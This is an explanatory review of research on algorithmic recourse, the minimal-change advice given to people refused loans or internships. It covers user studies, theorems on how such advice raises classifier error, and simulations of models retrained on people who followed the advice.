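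where $c$ is the cost of action $a$ to the person and $\nu$ sets how strongly cost puts people off. They offer two algorithms. One needs to know the costs, and comes with a guarantee that its average result approaches the best available as more people pass through. The limit on its shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ people, so four times as many people cut it by slightly less than half. The other algorithm estimates from experience how likely people are to follow advice, and has no guarantee.

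The researchers tested both algorithms on public records about credit, diabetes and criminal reoffending, using 1,000 people in sequence and repeating each test 10 times. On all three datasets, both algorithms improved more people's cases than two existing methods did. The algorithm that knew the costs did so without recommending costlier actions. When the researchers made the cost information unreliable, the other algorithm did about as well or better.

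The second factor in the formula is a weak point, because it gives a person who changes their record the same prospects as people who already had that record. Unvaccinated visitors without symptoms have a 65% chance of being free of Covid, so the formula assigns 65% to an unvaccinated visitor who hides her symptoms with cough drops, though her real chance is about 0.5%. The experiments share this assumption. Nobody in them carried out any advice. Instead, each action turned a person into a copy of someone else in the data and was scored by what had happened to that other person, with some random noise. An action that only fooled the model would therefore have counted as an improvement. The test also treated some impossible changes as possible, since it listed the number of past convictions and a score for family history of diabetes as changeable.

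In real use, the bank would see whether the borrower repaid, so advice that only gamed the model would show up as missed repayments. That is the main attraction of the idea, but the published tests could not examine it. One drawback is that the lender learns that advice doesn't work from the defaults of people who followed it. Another is that the algorithm chooses only among actions that would get the applicant approved by the current model, so it can't recommend an improvement that the model doesn't take into account.

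It also takes a long time to learn how a loan turns out. In an example from Kanamori and colleagues, the bank learns the outcome after two years, whereas feedback in their simulations arrived after about five more applicants on average. They acknowledge that long delays would leave the system with little to learn from at first. Its earliest applicants would therefore get untested advice. Advice to earn a degree or change careers would add years before the loan began.

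## How do people respond to such advice?

Kanamori and colleagues had to assume that people become steadily less likely to take advice as it gets harder to follow, and most methods also assume that people are most likely to make the smallest change. Whether they do depends on whether they understand the advice, prefer it to the alternatives, and then act on it, perhaps for years. Researchers have mostly studied the first two, using volunteers in imagined situations. There is less evidence on whether people act on the advice, and no study cited here tracked refused applicants from receiving minimal-change advice to their next application.

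### Do people understand it?

For a long time, researchers seldom tested how people respond to minimal-change explanations. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, cite a 2021 survey of more than 100 methods, which found that only 21% had been tested with users. The results are mixed. In one test they describe, people who saw minimal-change explanations predicted an AI system's decisions better than people who saw none. In another, judges assessing defendants before trial misread the explanations at first and ended up ignoring them.

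People can also draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support. In Upadhyay and colleagues' first experiment, some participants assumed that the skill with the largest recommended improvement mattered most. That was a reasonable guess there, because every skill had the same five-star scale. But the same reasoning would mislead our bank applicant, because the letter about her income leaves out her debts, which count for more per pound.

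### Do people succeed with it?

Upadhyay and colleagues asked people recruited online to act as career counsellors for students whom an employer had refused an internship. Each counsellor saw a student's ratings in four skills, from zero to five stars, and some feedback from the hiring manager. The counsellor then picked up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star to a skill. A logistic regression decided whether the student got the internship. For any student, only seven combinations of courses would succeed.

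The students also needed the internship quickly because they were struggling to pay their rent, so participants earned a bonus of five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and one cent for one that took three. The hiring model and the explanations ignored the timetable, much as a lender's model ignores an applicant's childcare. In some tasks, the courses in the minimal-change explanation fitted into two semesters, but in others they took three, even though one of the seven successful combinations took only two.

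Each experiment compared one kind of feedback with reason codes, the kind of list that US lenders send. Here the codes were the three most important skills, in order. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the feedback named in the row and the second is for the reason codes. Waiting times are in semesters.

| Feedback compared with the ranked list | Participants | Students accepted | Wait when the timetable fitted | Wait when it conflicted | Participants who preferred it to the list |
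|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minimal-change explanation | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two minimal-change explanations | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

Counsellors who saw a single minimal-change explanation got students accepted about as often as those who saw a list of three skills, although the explanation gave the exact number of stars to aim for. Most counsellors followed the explanation even when the timetable conflicted with it. The averages imply that, out of 100 students with a conflicting timetable, counsellors who saw the list got about 41 accepted after two semesters, while those who saw the minimal-change explanation got about 8 accepted. Counsellors mentioned time more often in their written comments when they had worked from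 the list.

Two explanations did much better than the list on acceptance. When one of the two fitted the timetable, they also cut the average wait from 2.34 semesters to 2.13. When neither fitted, participants felt they had no choice but to follow one of them, and the wait was the longest in the study. However, the average wait includes only students who got in, so quick plans that failed don't affect it. A student who would lose her flat after two semesters would be better off with a counsellor who had the list, while one who could wait would be better off if the counsellor had two explanations.

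Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the conflicting timetables because an algorithm never knows everything that matters to a person. That is reasonable, but they designed those timetables so that the recommended courses would not fit. The experiment therefore shows that precise advice can lead people away from a better plan, but not how often. The list also had advantages that real ones lack. It ranked skills by the model's true weights, students could improve every skill, and improving one never hurt. In the credit data that Cheon and colleagues studied, many lists contained no feature that would have worked alone.

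The experiments did not measure gaming, but the researchers limited how much the explanations revealed because employers and lenders worry about it. They left the numbers off the bar chart and stopped at two minimal-change explanations, since an applicant with enough of them could reconstruct the rule. For a simple model, two can be enough. Suppose our bank tells the applicant that it would have lent to her with an income of £45,000 and her present debts, or with her present income and debts of £2,500. If she knows that the boundary is a straight line, she can work out the whole rule by drawing the line through both points.

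### Do people prefer the smallest change?

About three quarters of the participants preferred the minimal-change format, including in the experiment where it did not get students accepted more often. They liked its exact numbers. But this is a preference for the format, and people who like exact numbers may still not want the smallest change.

Tominaga and colleagues tested this with 362 people. Participants' acceptance of the advice did not correlate with the size of the change. Their willingness to act on it was highest for the smallest change and roughly constant for all larger ones. This gives some support for recommending the smallest change, but it doesn't fit the steady decline in Kanamori and colleagues' formula. If this holds for real applicants, a lender that can't offer the smallest change loses little by recommending a somewhat larger one that is safer or more useful.

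In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 20 people each considered 20 refused loan applications and chose between two ways to get approved. One option was nearer by ordinary distance, and the other was nearer by a distance weighted by how hard the researchers thought each feature was to change. Participants chose the ordinary nearest option in about 64% of cases. That is more than the 50% expected by chance, but it partly reflects how poorly the researchers had guessed what people find hard to change. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrow less. Two others agreed that the loan amount was the easiest thing to change, but one thought education was the hardest and the other thought credit score was.

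In the first session of the main study, 41 people made 25 choices between pairs of options. The researchers used these choices, rather than their own guesses, to estimate how hard each person found each feature to change. In a second session, participants chose between the ordinary nearest option and one based on the estimates for them. They chose the personal one 80% of the time, and only two people chose it in fewer than half the cases. People chose round figures and exact ones equally often.

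In the second session, the interviewer also measured people's limits by making the option each person had chosen more demanding step by step, for example by raising the required income by $500 at a time, until the person switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant ruled out any income rise above 20% because it would mean changing jobs. Another would not aim for a credit score above 780 because that would take years of on-time payments. The researchers classified both options as acceptable in only 32 of the 369 cases. In the other 337, the person had at most one acceptable option, so the relative size of the changes could hardly matter.

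The study's model of people's preferences correctly predicted the choice in 27 of those 32 cases, the reported 84% accuracy. The researchers built the model from the same interviews and acknowledge that it may fit them too closely. They recruited most participants through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and the participants were imagining a refusal. Someone who needs the money might accept a change that a volunteer rules out.

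### Does it help to ask people first?

A lender could ask applicants about the limits on what they can change before giving advice. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization*, Koh, Kim and Jo (2024) had participants adjust their own advice in a prototype. According to Budde and colleagues' summary of the results, participants were less frustrated when they could rule out features or set ranges for them. Ranking the features by priority made the task feel more demanding.

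Budde and colleagues' simulation supports this. When an exhaustive search took applicants' rankings into account, the share of its advice that relied on their least preferred features fell only from 61% to 44%, because the search had to recommend realistic combinations of values. A ranking also can't show whether a feature is hard or impossible to change. A lender that asks only one question should therefore ask what the applicant can't change, even though the lender will sometimes have no advice to give as a result.

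Asking people for their preferences may also please them without improving the advice. Budde and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Uth and colleagues in which people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, but did not consistently respond better to advice that followed them. A lender could therefore raise satisfaction scores by asking for preferences and then ignoring them, so those scores are weak evidence that personalised advice works.

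The best way to ask people about their preferences is still unclear. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two interfaces for a fictional loan. One asked people a few questions chosen by an algorithm, and the other let them change any feature and request new plans. With only 12 participants, none of the differences in ratings were statistically significant. Participants praised the freedom of the open interface but made little use of it, and one complained that the interface took too long and confused her.

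### What borrowers did when they saw their own score

The best evidence on behaviour concerns people who already had loans. In June 2015 Sallie Mae, a US student lender, began showing customers their FICO score on its website, along with two reason codes. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, followed 406,994 of its borrowers for two years. All of them could log in to see the page, and a randomly chosen 90% were also notified by email that their score was available, though the emails did not include the score.

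Fewer than half of those people opened an email in the first year. About 21% looked at their score, roughly 8 percentage points more than in the group without emails. After a year, 17.5% of the people without emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The emails reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points, or about 2,300 of the 326,609 people who went on receiving them. Average scores rose by 0.7 points from a base of 676.

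Repayment changed as well as the score. The average effects are small because most people never looked at their scores. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that, among people who looked because of the emails, the chance of a late payment fell by 9 percentage points and the average score rose by 8.2 points. This estimate assumes that the emails had no effect on people who read them but didn't log in.

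People with fairly low scores, between 600 and 638, benefited most. Their rate of late payment fell by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.4 for everyone else. People with the lowest scores benefited much less and were more likely to have debts at least 90 days overdue. Many refused applicants may be in that position. The effect on late payments faded and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the second year, but the gain in scores remained.

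Specific instructions do not seem to have caused the fall in late payments. About 30% of borrowers saw reason codes they could not directly act on, such as one about how long they had held their accounts, and late payments fell even among people without an actionable code. In a survey that 3,511 borrowers answered, the emails made no difference to how well people could identify good credit habits, which most could already do. But recipients were 7 percentage points more likely to know roughly what their score was, and less likely to overestimate it. Fewer than 1% of borrowers answered, so the survey may not represent the rest.

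If that explanation is right, these borrowers knew what to do but had misjudged how much they needed to do it. A minimal-change explanation could help similarly by showing people how far they are from approval, even if they ignore the change it recommends. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't give anyone a target. Credit files also omit income and savings, so some people may have paid reported debts on time by neglecting something else.

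### Raising a score in time to borrow

A borrower who wants a loan soon has a different incentive, since the score has to be high only on the day the lender checks it. In *Credit Score Doctors*, Hu, Huang and Simonov (2020) studied US homebuyers, whose lenders sort credit scores into bands. People were more likely to buy a house after their score crossed into a higher band. These buyers were also more likely to become delinquent on a credit account within four years of buying than buyers who had been in the same band all along. The pattern was not confined to the lowest bands or to the years before the financial crisis.

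Hu and colleagues think some buyers raise their scores strategically, so a score at the time of purchase is less informative than it seems. Chance could produce part of the pattern. Scores fluctuate, and someone who has just crossed a threshold is more likely to have a temporarily high score than someone who has been above it for years. The recent crosser's later record should therefore be worse even without any deliberate effort to raise the score. The gap was larger where house prices had recently risen fast, which the researchers take as a sign that the incentive to buy played a part. But rising prices may also have drawn in buyers who were stretching their budgets.

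The comparison doesn't show how anyone's score rose. A buyer might have reduced their debt by paying off a card, or a relative might have added them to a card account with a long history of on-time payments. The second tactic can raise a US credit score without making the person any better able to repay. None of the studies cited here measures how people who use it later repay their own loans. Hu and colleagues recommend that lenders look at a longer history of scores as well as the latest one, which would make a rise just before an application count for less.

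## Do decisions become less accurate when many people follow the advice?

Homebuyers whose credit scores had just crossed into a higher band were worse risks than their scores suggested. Minimal-change advice takes everyone who follows it just over a threshold, so a lender that advises thousands of people might expect to make more mistakes. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) worked out when advice leads to more mistakes. They compared how often a model is wrong about a population without advice with how often it is wrong after people have acted on advice.

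The result depends on what the action does to the target, and they considered two extremes. In the compliant case, a person who changes their features gets the same chance of a good outcome as people who had those features all along. In the defiant case, their chance stays as it was. If $x_0$ is the old record and $x$ the new one,

$$\text{compliant: } P(Y=1 \mid x_0, x) = P(Y=1 \mid x), \qquad \text{defiant: } P(Y=1 \mid x_0, x) = P(Y=1 \mid x_0).$$

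König and colleagues call the defiant case gaming, a word that Fokkema and colleagues avoided because it suggests bad faith. The hospital visitor who takes cough drops is defiant, while Kanamori and colleagues assumed that their simulated borrowers were compliant. Most real groups would be a mixture, with an error rate between the two extremes.

### Why the error rises in both cases

Suppose a lender has the best possible model, which gives the true probability of repayment for people with each record. The lender approves everyone whose probability is at least one half. It still makes mistakes, because some people with the same record repay and others don't. If it refuses people with a 10% chance of repaying, about one in ten of them would have repaid.

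The smallest change moves such a person exactly to the decision boundary, where people have an even chance of repaying. If she is compliant, approving her is therefore wrong half the time. If she is defiant, her chance of repaying is still 10%, so approving her is wrong 90% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to anyone whose original chance $q$ is below one half. The probability of a wrong decision about them rises from $q$ to ½ in the compliant case and to $1-q$ in the defiant case. Adding up these increases over everyone who acts gives the theorem that advice raises the error of the best possible model, no matter who follows it, provided that larger changes are harder to make. The rise is exactly twice as large in the defiant case.

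Real models aren't the best possible, but the result also holds for fairly accurate ones. In the defiant case, the error can't fall if at least half of the refused people who act would have failed. In the compliant case, that share must be larger, and how much larger depends on how far the true chances on the model's boundary are from one half.

### What happens to a thousand applicants

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two groups of equal size. Two features each average 1 among people who will repay and −1 among people who won't. Within each group, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The most accurate rule approves anyone whose features add up to zero or more. It misclassifies 12.4% of people (the paper rounds this to 0.1). The table shows what happens if everyone the lender refuses follows the advice.

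| Per 1,000 applicants | No advice | All compliant | All defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Able to repay | 500 | 688 | 500 |
| Approved but unable to repay | 62 | 312 | 500 |
| Refused but able to repay | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 12.4% | 31.2% | 50% |

If only a random half of the refused people follow the advice, the error in the compliant case rises half as far, to 21.8%.

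The error rate is much higher in the compliant case, even though 188 more people can now repay. It doesn't reflect this gain because it counts correctly refusing someone the same as lending to someone who repays. With no advice, the lender correctly refuses 438 people. When everyone who was refused moves to the boundary, the lender loses those easy correct decisions and has to make 500 decisions that are no better than coin tosses.

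*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) scores the lender differently, counting a repaid loan as +1, a default as −1 and a refusal as zero. With no advice, the lender scores 438 − 62 = 376. In the compliant case, it scores 688 − 312 = 376, the same total, because lending to people on the boundary adds nothing on average. In the defiant case, its score falls to zero.

It is harder to judge whether applicants are better off overall in the compliant case. Of the 500 people who get a loan only because of the advice, 250 default, and Fokkema and colleagues rightly point out that a default harms the borrower too. The answer depends on how much a default hurts compared with the benefits of a loan and a better financial position, and the error rate doesn't measure either.

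### The damage comes from stopping at the boundary

In the compliant case, the error rises only because the advice moves people just far enough to be approved. If a person has a probability $q$ of repaying, refusing her is wrong with probability $q$. If her chance rises to $p$ and the lender approves her, the approval is wrong with probability $1-p$. The error therefore doesn't rise if $p$ is at least $1-q$. For example, someone who starts with a 10% chance of repaying would have to reach 90%.

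In the example, 12.4% of the refused people could have repaid. If everyone who was refused instead moved to where 87.6% of people repay, the error would stay at 12.4%. Everyone would get a loan, 876 of the 1,000 could repay, and the lender's score would double to 752. On average, the refused people would have to make a change about two thirds larger than the smallest one that would get them a loan.

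A larger change also gives the lender some protection against defiant applicants. When the advice stops at the boundary, the lender gains nothing from compliant applicants to offset its losses from defiant ones. When the advice goes to the 87.6% line, the lender gains overall as long as more than half of those who act are compliant.

Fokkema and colleagues recognize that the chance of success at the recommended point is crucial. Newer methods, which look for typical or robust records, don't take this chance into account, so they avoid raising the error only "by luck, but not by design". Fokkema and colleagues also argue that improvement-focused methods don't solve the problem, because the error can rise even if everybody is compliant. But in that case the error rises only if people end up on or near the boundary. König and colleagues' improvement-focused advice can require a 95% chance of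 success, which is well above the level needed to avoid this.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, tested this kind of advice on records from LendingClub, an online lender, and from a bank's credit card customers. Among the changes a person would find worth making, their method recommends the one with the highest chance of repayment. The lender consistently earned more this way than by recommending the smallest change. The experiment assumed that everyone complied, so it shows only how much the choice of recommendation matters when improvement is real.

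### Errors with trained models

Fokkema and colleagues also trained ordinary models, gave advice to everyone the models refused, and assumed that all of them followed it and were compliant. Three datasets were artificial, with two features each, so the researchers knew everyone's true chances. The other three were public records, so they had to estimate the chances with a separate model trained on data they had set aside. The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions before and after advice for four of the ten models. For the public records, the advice comes from Wachter and colleagues' method.

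| Model | Moons (artificial) | Circles (artificial) | Two clouds (artificial) | Census income | Home equity | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 → 32 | 52 → 36 | 14 → 35 | 21 → 30 | 27 → 40 | 17 → 5 |
| Boosted trees | 7 → 25 | 18 → 27 | 14 → 35 | 15 → 5 | 19 → 21 | 7 → 7 |
| Naive Bayes | 13 → 33 | 16 → 16 | 16 → 29 | 18 → 76 | 29 → 45 | 18 → 6 |
| Neural network (layers of 8 and 16) | 3 → 26 | 17 → 19 | 13 → 39 | 16 → 38 | 27 → 44 | 6 → 6 |

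The error rose in most cases. One exception was logistic regression on the circles data, where people who succeed form a ring inside a ring of people who fail. Logistic regression can only draw a straight line, which cuts through both rings and misclassifies about half of the people. People from the outer ring who move to the nearest point on the line often land inside the inner ring, where most people succeed.

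The error of the boosted trees on the census data fell from 15% to 5%. Only 24% of people in these records have the higher income the model predicts, so a model with 15% error must be right about more than four in five of the people it refuses. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that exceptions like this may occur because a model does little better than guessing among those people, but that can't explain this case. The advice must instead have taken people to records where the estimated chance of the higher income was far above one half.

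The opposite happened with naive Bayes, a simple model that treats features as unrelated. Its error rose to 76%, the same as the share of people who lacked the higher income to begin with. Following the advice therefore got practically everyone accepted without improving their estimated chances of having that income.

In the Give Me Some Credit data, 93% of people repay, so a lender that approved everyone would be wrong only 7% of the time. Several models did worse than that before the advice. Training for the logistic regression gave defaulters as much total weight as repayers. A model trained this way refuses many people who would probably repay, and people on its decision boundary are much more likely than not to repay. Moving refused people to that boundary reduced the error from 17% to 5%. The estimates for some other models were too uncertain to show whether their error fell.

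### A lender that fears defaults

Lenders normally refuse some people who would probably repay, because a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez allow for this by letting the lender approve only people whose chance of repaying is at least $\gamma$, a threshold that reflects its costs. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, $\gamma$ is 0.8.

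Applying this rule to the thousand applicants reverses the result. The lender now approves 375 people, 20 of whom default, and refuses 625, 145 of whom would have repaid, so 16.5% of its decisions are wrong. If all 625 move to the new boundary and are compliant, four in five of them will repay. The error rate then falls to 14.5%, and the number of people able to repay rises from 500 to 855. The lender's profit doesn't change, because lending at the boundary still earns nothing on average.

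The theorem about the compliant case therefore depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which puts the boundary at one half. The result for the defiant case doesn't depend on that assumption. If all the refused applicants are defiant, the stricter lender also ends up approving 500 people who can't repay.

### When the lender moves the boundary first

A lender that knows people will follow its advice can account for this when it chooses its rule. Suppose refused applicants will act only if the advice requires a change of 1 or less, which is one standard deviation of either feature. The lender can then tighten its boundary by that distance and initially refuse some people it would have approved. Those people follow the advice and get their loans, while everyone it would have refused under the old boundary is now too far from the new one to act. The results for the example with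 equal costs are as follows.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Approved | Able to repay | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 500 | 500 | 124 |
| Advice, old boundary, compliant | 672 | 536 | 160 |
| Advice, old boundary, defiant | 672 | 500 | 196 |
| Advice, moved boundary, compliant | 500 | 527 | 97 |
| Advice, moved boundary, defiant | 500 | 500 | 124 |

Moving the boundary makes 172 people do extra work for a loan they would otherwise have got, and nobody new gets one. Fokkema and colleagues proved that in the defiant case this is the best the lender can do, so advice cannot reduce its lowest possible error and the applicants' effort is wasted. In the compliant case, 27 more people become able to repay and the lender makes fewer mistakes. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023), a plain-language summary of the work, states that getting a loan becomes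 harder for applicants.

The proof assumes that the lender can find a rule that exactly cancels the effect of its advice. This is possible in the example because everybody is willing to move the same distance, but a real lender would know much less about who will act. In the compliant case, the lender would make slightly fewer mistakes, 95 instead of 97, if it moved the boundary only about 86% as far as full cancellation requires. It would then approve about 24 people it would otherwise have refused.

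Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez found the same incentive with a more general rule. Their best policy refuses some people whose chance of repaying is already good enough, if those people can reach a better record with an amount of effort they would accept. On the credit card data, changing only the advice led few people to improve, but changing the policy as well led many to. They argue that the extra effort is likely to leave people better off in the long run. That may be true for someone who pays down expensive debt, but the lender makes this choice for them.

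*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) models a lender that can approve an applicant, refuse her or set her a requirement to complete first. Completing it makes her more valuable to the lender, and unprofitable applicants find it at least as hard as profitable ones do. The lender's best policy is to refuse people with low scores, approve those with high scores and set a requirement for those in between, unless the requirement can offset the loss from unprofitable applicants or keep all of them out. Some people in the middle group would have been refused if the lender could not set requirements and now have a chance of a loan, while others would have been approved automatically and now have to complete the requirement first.

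Their real-world example is Path to Apple Card, which gives some rejected credit card applicants personal steps, such as paying on time and reducing debt. One applicant had to reduce credit card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. In January 2024, Apple reported that more than 200,000 people had got the card after completing the programme. We can't tell from that figure how many of them Apple would have approved outright without the programme.

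A stricter rule can remove all errors when improvement is certain. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring test where everyone above some true skill level can do the job. If that level is 60 and applicants can raise their skill by 5 points, any pass mark from 60 to 65 gives perfect decisions, because everyone who passes is able and every able person can pass with some effort. The paper's measure of error doesn't count that effort. In its experiments with trained models, people's improvements barely raised a standard model's accuracy, because new correct acceptances and new mistakes mostly cancelled out. Models with a heavier penalty for wrong acceptances made more errors before people improved but far fewer afterwards.

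### Does recourse need rethinking?

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that researchers should reconsider whether the current approach is desirable. They don't accept cases where it helps as a defense, because something suitable for wide use should help nearly all the time. Fokkema takes a milder position in a summary, writing that the explanations can still be useful where nobody has to act on them.

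Fokkema and colleagues argue convincingly against advice that takes people only as far as a boundary where half of them fail. Their argument is much weaker against recourse in general, because they count advice as harmful whenever the error rate rises. By that standard, a university could do harm by helping hundreds of weak applicants become promising ones, because weak applicants are easier to judge correctly. They acknowledge that their conclusions might change if users and institutions had different losses.

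The comparison also covers only a single decision. A borrower who raises her income will still have the higher income when she applies for her next loan, and a lender would normally retrain its model on people who had followed its advice. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions and applicants who keep adapting to each other. In that model, advice combined with checks for cheating could lead to full improvement among applicants. The result depends on the checks, which a one-off comparison between compliant and defiant applicants leaves out.

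The number of defiant people may depend on how much advice a lender gives. In Chen and colleagues' model, applicants share what they learn, so each recommendation shows others a record they can imitate by misreporting their own. The researchers simulated this using data on law students, incomes and German credit, with randomly drawn costs for improving and for misreporting. As the lender advised more of the people it had refused, a smaller share of them made real changes and a larger share misreported. A profit-maximizing lender therefore has a reason to withhold advice, even though it benefits from each real improvement. Subsidies that made real changes cheaper had the opposite effect, and as the cost of those changes approached zero, nearly everyone chose to make them.

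## What happens when the model is retrained on people who followed its advice?

The lenders in the last section chose a rule and kept it, but a real lender retrains its model on recent applicants, some of whom will have followed its earlier advice. If our applicant raises her income to £45,000 and gets her loan, her record and its outcome go into the data for the next model. One such record makes no difference, but ten thousand can move the boundary those people have just crossed. When a model's decisions or advice change the population, and so the data for later models, researchers call it a performative effect.

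### Models that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its general form. One of their examples is a bank that judges an applicant to be risky, charges her a high interest rate, and thereby makes her more likely to default. Write $\theta$ for a model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the population of people and outcomes that results from using it, and $\ell$ for a measure of its error. Retraining then repeats one step:

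$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Each new model is the best fit to the population that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the population it produces gives the same model.

One of their examples can be restated for loans. Half of a bank's applicants have strong records and half have weak ones. If forecasts had no influence, 70% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones would repay. But the bank sets interest rates by its forecasts, so repayment rises by 2 points for every 10 points a forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points it is below. The first model, trained on old data, forecasts 70% and 30%. Once the bank uses it, 74% and 26% repay. The second model forecasts 74% and 26%, and repayment moves to 74.8% and 25.2%. After a few more rounds, both forecasts and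 repayment settle at 75% and 25%. The forecasts are then accurate for the people who receive them, so further retraining changes nothing.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, even by the bank's own measure of error. In this example, forecasts of 83% and 17% have a slightly lower average squared error than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), although they are less accurate about each group's repayment rate. Their error is lower because they push repayment to 77% and 23%, and outcomes are easier to forecast when the rates are further from 50%. Neither measure includes the harm to weak applicants, 30% of whom would have repaid if the bank's forecasts had not affected them.

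Retraining can also cycle without ever settling. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and crowd onto it otherwise. A model that forecasts a jam will be wrong, the next will forecast a clear road and be wrong too, and no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most the population can shift per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ the minimum curvature of the error measure, and $\beta$ the maximum rate at which its slope can change. The condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the loan example, each round leaves a fifth of the distance.

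They also simulated a bank that retrained a credit model on 18,357 borrowers who were gaming it. The borrowers could alter three of ten features, such as the number of credit lines they had open, but doing so never changed whether they repaid. The model settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter. When they were easy to alter, it never settled, and in a version with two features it swung back and forth.

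Everyone in that simulation shifted by the same amount, so the order of the borrowers stayed the same, and a bank could cancel the shift by moving its cut-off. Minimal-change advice moves only refused people, by different amounts, and leaves them all on the decision boundary, where no new cut-off can separate them from the people who were already there. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) gives examples in which retraining finds the best model if people's responses change only the average of the data, but settles on a worse one if they also change its spread. Minimal-change advice changes both, because it gathers refused people along the boundary.

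Later theory is more encouraging about whether retraining settles. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome for each record is a weighted sum of a stable signal, which no model influences, and the current model's own prediction. If $f^*$ is the signal and $f_t$ the current model, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two weights (this $\beta$ is not the one above) and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions that the bank chooses. The sequence converges to a multiple of $f^*$ whenever $\delta$ is large enough that $1 + \delta$ exceeds the size of $\beta$, however strong the model's influence. But the result depends on an influence that is proportional to the prediction. When refused people bunch together just past a boundary, outcomes change sharply for records there and hardly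 at all elsewhere.

Avasarala and colleagues applied the theory to recourse, where people act to raise a score. They proved that repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model if people move little enough in response to it. The limit is stricter when actions take less effort and have larger knock-on effects on other features and on the target. The proof doesn't show whether the model changes in a person's favor before it settles, which someone spending two years on a degree needs to know.

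### The first simulations of repeated advice

Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, were the first to simulate a model that repeatedly gives advice and learns from the people who follow it. They started with a trained model and a fixed set of people, each recorded as having a good or bad outcome. In each of 50 rounds, they picked 5% of the people with bad outcomes at random, changed their records as the advice recommended, and trained the model further on the updated records. By the end, the records of most people who began with bad outcomes had changed. They ran every simulation five times.

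The researchers compared five ways of generating the advice. Wachter and colleagues' method searches for the nearest accepted record. REVISE and CLUE first train a second model to learn what realistic records look like, then search only among those. DiCE produces a varied set of suggestions, from which the researchers drew one at random. Greedy looks for records that the model classifies with high confidence.

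The researchers used seven datasets. Four were artificial, each with 1,000 people and two features. The other three came from public records on borrowers in financial difficulty, credit card defaults and California house prices, each cut down to 5,000 cases with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. For every combination, they tried a logistic regression, a neural network and a group of five neural networks.

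They measured the damage by calculating each model's F-score on people kept out of the simulation. The F-score combines how many of the model's acceptances are correct with how many of the people it should accept are accepted. On the artificial data where good and bad cases overlap, the F-score fell by about 5 to 10 percentage points under the mildest methods, REVISE and CLUE, and generally fell further under the others. By the end, a retrained model could give a different decision from the original for nearly 25% of people, including some who had never received any advice.

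The size of the effect depended on the data. Where a straight line separated good from bad cases perfectly, retraining changed the model a good deal but hardly changed its F-score. The F-score fell most where the model was already weak. On the credit card records, which were the hardest to classify, the group of networks lost more than 10 points on average. Logistic regression usually lost more than the networks did. On the real records, searching among realistic profiles no longer protected the model, perhaps because it is harder to learn what a realistic borrower looks like than to learn the shape of two artificial clusters.

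Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the process with a bank. Refused applicants move just across the boundary, the next model learns to classify people like them as good cases, and the boundary shifts towards the people the bank still refuses. The next round of advice then requires a smaller change, so the bank lends to more people who are less and less likely to repay. They argue that each person's easy route to approval harms others, and that the usual calculation leaves this harm out. A university that noticed more students failing might stop giving applicants advice, which would disadvantage later applicants.

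They proposed adding that cost to the calculation:

minimise (shortfall from a yes) + $\lambda_1$ × (cost to the person) + $\lambda_2$ × (cost to others).

They tried three ways to do this. The first raised the score that a recommended record must reach, the second penalized records on which the current model would make a large error if the person turned out to be a good case, and the third pulled recommendations towards the average record of people with good outcomes. All three take people further past the boundary. On the artificial data, they limited the changes at least as well as REVISE and CLUE, and combining them with those methods worked better still. On the real records the benefit was smaller, though the second method reduced the loss of accuracy on the borrower and house price data.

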